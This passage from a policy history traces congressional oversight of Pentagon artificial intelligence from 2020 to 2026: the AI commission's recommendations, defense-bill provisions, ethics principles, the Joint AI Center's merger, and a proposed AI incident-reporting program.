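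The defense secretary would choose candidates by competition and confirm in writing that admitting each one was essential to research on critical technology or otherwise served national security. The Department of Homeland Security would make the final decision. The bill allowed 100 people in the first year, rising to 500 a year from fiscal 2025, not counting spouses and children. Each application would carry a $2,000 fee, a quarter of which would go to science scholarships for students who agreed to work for the Pentagon.

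Stefanik's support for the bill was notable because she had twice pressed Michael Griffin about foreign spying at universities. She presented it as a way to attract and keep the best minds in *Langevin, Stefanik Introduce Legislation to Retain Top Talent for National Security* (2020), their announcement, which Vote Smart reproduced. The selection process offered some reassurance on security because it admitted people individually and provided for any clearances they needed.

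Other parts of the House defense bill addressed the worry about spying more directly. Despite privacy objections, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, won an amendment letting the Pentagon collect information on American and foreign students doing basic research on national security projects, according to FCW's *NDAA could require closer tracking of DOD researchers* (2020). Another provision called for a public list of foreign talent programs that threatened national security.

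The House included the Pathway Act in its defense bill, but on a much smaller scale. Thomas (2020), in *FY21 NDAA*, reported a limit of 10 people a year through fiscal 2030 and 100 a year after that. Over the first ten years, this version would have admitted at most 100 scientists, compared with 4,000 under the original bill. At the hearing, Langevin called the House version a start and said he wanted to expand it rapidly.

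The negotiators dropped even this version from the final act. The separate bill never got past the House committees that received it, chiefly Judiciary, which handles immigration. At the September hearing, Langevin had asked which other committees the commission was working with. Schmidt named only the two Armed Services committees, but a written answer later listed a dozen more, including both Judiciary committees. The House approved the idea again in its fiscal 2022 defense bill and in a 2022 competitiveness bill, according to a floor speech reproduced by Vote Smart, but it never became law.

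### Ethics and weapons that fire on their own

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI on February 24, 2020, based on proposals from the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt then chaired. They covered both combat and other uses:

- **Responsible:** people must use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
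- **Traceable:** staff must understand the technology, and its data and design must be open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system must have a defined use, and the department must test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Testing was the most obvious obstacle to carrying these out. RAND had found two months earlier that the methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, especially where a failure could kill people. Bias was another. At the September hearing, Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, cited a federal study in which facial recognition falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. He worried about how such errors would affect the choice of targets.

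The principles did not forbid weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Schmidt overstated the policy when he told the subcommittee that the military had a rule requiring a "human in the loop". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them.

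Langevin did not challenge Schmidt on the point. In his opening statement, he listed ethical requirements for "responsible American-built AI" among the commission's tasks. He then asked how the United States could protect itself from countries that might not adopt similar safeguards, and how it could press others to use AI responsibly. Schmidt said he knew of no technical way to stop China from misusing technology it already had. Work pointed to a meeting that week at which 100 officials from 13 democracies had discussed the ethical use of military AI.

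When Langevin asked about international efforts, Work named the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as the main forum. Langevin thanked him without saying what limits he would support. Stefanik's provision on responsible purchasing, which became section 235, required the Pentagon to assess whether it had the experts and procedures to apply its own principles when it bought AI, but it set no limits.

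### Secrecy and industry ties

Critics objected that the commission worked in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group in Washington, sued it in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. Government lawyers replied that the commission was not an agency covered by the Freedom of Information Act. On December 3, 2019, federal judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was, relying on Congress's decision to place the commission in the executive branch, a decision Trump had disputed.

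The government next argued that a body covered by that act could not also be an advisory committee, which by law must usually meet in public. McFadden rejected that argument too on June 1, 2020, and the commission began holding public meetings that summer. By then it had issued the March recommendations that Langevin and Stefanik were turning into amendments, so it had prepared them largely in private.

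Critics also objected to the commission's ties to industry. Besides Schmidt, formerly of Google, its members included Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, Amazon cloud chief Andrew Jassy, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. These companies sold cloud computing or AI services to the government, or hoped to sell more, and some of the commission's proposals could benefit them directly. For example, a national research resource might buy computing power from them.

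The commissioners considered close cooperation with industry necessary. In a written answer after the September hearing, they told Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican, that American companies produced many of the major advances in AI and that their investments "dwarf federal R&D". That is a good reason to consult technology executives, but it does not explain how the commission kept their business interests from shaping its advice.

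## The final AI report, the last defense bills and the end of the Joint AI Center, 2021–2023

The AI commission gave Congress its 751-page final report in March 2021, with draft legislation in an appendix. Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them under the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. On March 12, his new cyber and innovation subcommittee and the House Oversight Committee's national security subcommittee jointly questioned four commissioners. Stefanik was still the senior Republican on Langevin's subcommittee, but Jim Banks had taken over that post by July.

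### What the commission wanted

The commissioners wanted the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Robert Work, the vice chairman, defined this as having the foundation to use AI widely across the force. He feared that the armed forces would lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

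Work asked for $8 billion a year for defense AI research and development by 2025, more than eight times the Congressional Research Service's rough figure for fiscal 2020. Eric Schmidt, the chairman, put the total for defense and civilian AI research at up to $40 billion a year.

Work also called for more science and technology spending overall. This gave Langevin's budget argument outside support that the commission's early advice had not provided. Work thought the $8 billion was reasonable because the department's research and development budget was the largest in its history, but he did not say which programs should be cut to make room for it.

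The fiscal 2021 NDAA had allowed the defense secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. Work wanted Congress to require one, with three chairs and a place for the intelligence agencies, so that senior leaders would match money to priorities and push the department to adopt AI. He also wanted the under secretary for research to co-chair the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who review what new weapons need to do.

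The commissioners proposed that the Joint AI Center concentrate on getting AI applications into use and leave difficult research to others. It would lend experts to the services and run the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform with secure cloud computing, data, trained models and development tools. Work did not want the center to become a clearinghouse for every AI project, so the plan let it offer the services more help but gave it no control over their AI budgets. The commission also wanted a fund to turn AI prototypes into working equipment, but would have put the under secretary for research in charge of the money.

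Workforce problems threatened the 2025 goal. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn said many of the military and civilian experts the commission first consulted had left government because they could not keep working on AI. She called the lack of digital careers in the military arguably the biggest obstacle to modernization. The commission's proposed digital service academy would take up to seven years to graduate its first class, so Stefanik asked what could help sooner. Clyburn suggested specialist corps in which people could be promoted while staying in AI. Work said the military already had good programmers but needed a way to identify them and assign them to software teams.

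### Langevin's questions on software and unfinished business

Langevin asked whether the Pentagon could get AI from companies and universities faster than through its normal purchasing process, and whether two recent changes would help. One was the software acquisition pathway, a separate purchasing process for software programs that Congress created in the fiscal 2020 NDAA. Under it, a team delivers a working version early and keeps improving it, instead of settling every detail years in advance.

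The other change was a trial of a single budget line for software, known as Budget Activity 8, which let selected programs pay for development, purchasing and maintenance from the same money. Congress normally funds these separately for equipment, and officials cannot freely use one kind of money for another purpose. That suits a ship, which a yard designs, builds and later repairs, but a software team may fix a fault, add a feature and begin the next version in the same week.

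Schmidt said the pathway helped but was not enough. Teaching officials to treat software differently had taken longer than he expected, and many software companies that wanted to work with the Pentagon could not find a buyer there. He suggested a program to insert new technology into the department.

Commissioner Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist and the first head of the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel, agreed that the single budget line was only a start. He said the department still bought software in large, occasional upgrades and needed buyers who understood both software and AI. Langevin had encountered a similar problem with the military laboratories, which had powers that went unused.

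He then returned to the subject of foreign talent. Louie told the House Armed Services Committee that China could not match America's best AI researchers and planned to apply their discoveries. He believed the United States made those discoveries because it attracted researchers from around the world and let them share ideas openly. Louie later recommended offering visas, after screening, to people who earned doctorates in science and technology, a far larger group than the few selected scientists covered by Langevin's own immigration bill.

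Langevin had asked the commissioners in September 2020 what Congress had left undone. This time he asked which of their defense recommendations still waiting for action mattered most. Schmidt mentioned keeping specialists and changing purchasing rules designed for large weapons. Work listed:

- the mandatory steering committee and the research chief's role on the requirements council;
- the shared digital platform, with the Joint AI Center promoting applications;
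- AI teams at the military's regional commands.

Work's model for the last item was Special Operations Command, where he and Schmidt had seen a commander build his own team and make remarkable progress. The example supports working closely with the people who will use a tool, but the progress seems to have depended on one commander's personal interest.

### Eleven amendments and the fiscal 2022 NDAA

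MeriTalk reported that on March 23, Langevin and Stefanik told an industry convention that they wanted more of the commission's advice in the next defense bill and that the AI workforce would be a priority. Langevin's subcommittee released its mark on July 27. Breaking Defense's *Tech Innovation, Spectrum Strategy Among House Markup Priorities* (2021) listed faster adoption of technology and the development of technical talent among his priorities. Langevin emphasized getting technology across the "valley of death", testing weapons against new threats and making it easier for small businesses to win contracts.

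When the full committee debated the bill, it adopted 11 amendments by Langevin and Stefanik based on the commission's advice. It did so by voice vote, which suggests that they met little opposition. Langevin's announcement, reproduced by Vote Smart, describes three of them:

- **Science and technology strategy:** the Pentagon would write one every four years, to give research time to produce results. The strategy would cover near-term and long-term goals, emphasize ethical use and inform the wider National Defense Strategy.
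- **Chief digital recruiting officer:** this official would concentrate on attracting and keeping people with digital skills.
- **Information strategy:** the Pentagon would plan how to compete with rivals over information, including how AI could help.

The first amendment addressed Langevin's earlier complaints that long-term research was neglected and policy came late. Other amendments covered readiness goals for AI and new ways of contracting, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*.

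President Biden signed the 2022 defense authorization act on December 27, 2021. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes many provisions that followed the commission's advice, though often in a weaker form or on a slower schedule.

| Commission's advice, March 2021 | Fiscal 2022 NDAA | Result |
|---|---|---|
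| Set AI readiness goals by the end of September 2021 | Section 226: set objectives within 180 days of the act, measure progress and report to Congress | Changed: a later deadline |
| Build a shared digital platform for AI | Section 227: make it easier to hire AI companies through the Joint AI Center's platform. Section 1531: plan wider digital infrastructure | Enacted in part |
| Require certification in emerging technology for critical posts | Section 228: executive courses, mandatory within five years for all generals, admirals and senior civilians | Changed: courses, but for more people |
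| Give developers shared data and trained models | Section 232: study whether to try out repositories of unclassified training data, and report within 270 days | Changed: a study first |
| Create military and civilian careers in software, data science and AI | Section 1118: create or update federal civilian job categories for software and data work | Changed: no military careers or separate AI category |
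| Carry out the commission's defense recommendations | Section 247: report each year for two years on which ones the Pentagon would carry out | Changed: a duty to answer, not to comply |

Section 226 gave Congress a way to check progress toward the 2025 goal. The measures had to cover skill gaps, investment in AI, war games, logistics, and business functions such as personnel and health care. The 180-day deadline fell in late June 2022, almost nine months later than the commission had wanted.

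Section 247 required the department to respond to each recommendation. If the secretary accepted one, he had to provide a timeline and a plan, and list any extra resources or legal powers he needed. He had to justify rejecting a recommendation or deciding that existing work already covered it. The section also required yearly briefings on progress and funding (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). These requirements lasted until late December 2023, almost a year after Langevin left Congress.

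In a floor speech, Langevin (2021) told the House he was proudest of the commission's recommendations. He also credited his subcommittee with a significant increase in early-stage research. Vote Smart reproduced the speech under the wrong title, *National Pulse Memorial*.

### The end of the Joint AI Center

On December 8, 2021, less than three weeks before the act became law, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the center merged into a larger office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The CDAO started work in February 2022 and took over fully that June. It combined the Joint AI Center, the department's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists.

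Hicks's stated reason was that the department needed to coordinate its work on data, AI and digital services more closely. The commission's own plan helps explain this need, because its shared platform depended on data, software and cloud computing as well as AI models, and the Joint AI Center did not control all of these. But the commissioners had proposed strengthening the center as a separate office.

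The new office's head reported to the deputy secretary, so the merger kept the reporting line that the center's director had gained in the fiscal 2021 NDAA. The new office also inherited work that Congress had given the center just before the merger. Section 227 required the Pentagon to change the center's platform, and section 1531 gave the center a seat on the group planning digital infrastructure.

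Langevin's last subcommittee mark, for fiscal 2023, followed in June 2022. The subcommittee asked for a briefing on how the Pentagon would build independent testing into the life cycle of an AI model, MeriTalk reported. Independent testing matters because a team under pressure to deliver a tool has a reason to overlook the tool's faults. The subcommittee also wanted a report on how the department would teach its ethical principles as part of its AI education strategy.

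The mark was more critical of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's program to link sensors and weapons across the services. Officials had signed an implementation plan in March 2022, but each service was running its own effort. The subcommittee complained that nobody could tell what the program would deliver, when, or at what cost.

It asked the defense secretary to list every related project by the end of 2022, with its cost, schedule and performance goals, and to explain how the department would pay for any missing capabilities. It also asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, for a review by March 31, 2023. RAND had found a similar problem with the Joint AI Center in 2019.

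### Oversight after Langevin

Langevin left Congress in January 2023. On June 7 he advised the House Intelligence Committee, on which he had served from 2007 to 2015. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Jim Langevin* (2023), he warned that whoever won the race with China to develop and use AI could gain an insurmountable advantage. He also noted that some of AI's builders were among the strongest supporters of regulating it, and said Congress should take the lead.

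He advised helping the intelligence agencies work with unfamiliar companies and offer staff more flexible careers. He now worked in the private sector, where he said he almost daily met companies with useful technology but no clear way to supply it to the government. Schmidt and Clyburn had described largely the same problems to him two years earlier.

The Government Accountability Office found some of the same problems at the Pentagon. In June 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That December it reported that the department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, which made it hard to judge how many more specialists it needed.

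Congress also returned to the idea of a mandatory steering committee. In December 2025, negotiators included one in their compromise text for the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). It would study the military implications of highly advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most kinds of mental work). The commission's version would have covered emerging technology more broadly and helped direct money to it.

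On May 14, 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, told the successor to Langevin's subcommittee that the office's targeting and data systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the statement he said they had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he did not explain how the office had measured either reduction.

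In 2021, Work had told Langevin that AI could reduce civilian casualties by making targeting more precise. Stanley reported speed and the number of targets but gave no error rates or casualty figures, so his testimony doesn't show whether AI had done this. It is better evidence that the military was now using AI on a large scale. The main targeting system, Maven Smart System, which grew out of Jack Shanahan's old program, Project Maven, had more than 50,000 users.

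The department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users, but the office had trained just over 30,000 people through it, or about one for every 40 users, though some may have had training elsewhere. Stanley also said the Pentagon would consider combining its efforts to link sensors and weapons as it turned Maven Smart System into a permanent program. Langevin's subcommittee had complained four years earlier that this work was scattered.

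Later that month, the subcommittee's leaders proposed a program for reporting AI failures. The draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon track, analyze and fix incidents and weaknesses at every stage from development to use. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley (Brown, 2026), explains that an incident could include unintended harm, a serious loss of performance or a system operating outside its approved limits. Foreseeable harm could count even if none occurred.

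Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report problems in good faith with some protection from retaliation. Brown thought the draft too vague because it did not define "harm" or make clear who had to report. She also warned that companies might hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models. Wiley advises government contractors, who would bear some of the burden, but the concern is reasonable because early access helps officials find faults before deployment. Still, without a common system, one unit might never learn that another had already seen the same failure.

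Other parts of the draft covered subjects Langevin had pressed. Section 211 would require the under secretary for research to review the proposed budgets for categories 6.1 to 6.3 and certify whether each was adequate. The defense secretary would then have to tell Congress which budgets were found inadequate and what he proposed to do about them. If this rule had applied in 2020, Congress would have learned which budgets Michael Griffin considered too small, although the department could still have left them unchanged.

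Section 1511 would let the Pentagon use any of its main types of funding throughout a software program's life, which goes further than the single budget line Langevin had asked about. Section 1513 would require new rules on testing, human involvement and record-keeping for autonomous weapons and for AI that only recommends or influences decisions about using force.

The committee approved the bill, including the incident-reporting program, by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, MeriTalk reported. Its subcommittees had published drafts that year without first voting on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House then used the committee's text as the basis for the bill it narrowly passed on July 22. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

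Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the Senate's version of the bill on July 14. On September 18, the watchdog group POGO wrote that the two chambers were about to begin negotiations and that the Senate might rely on its committee's bill without first passing its own.
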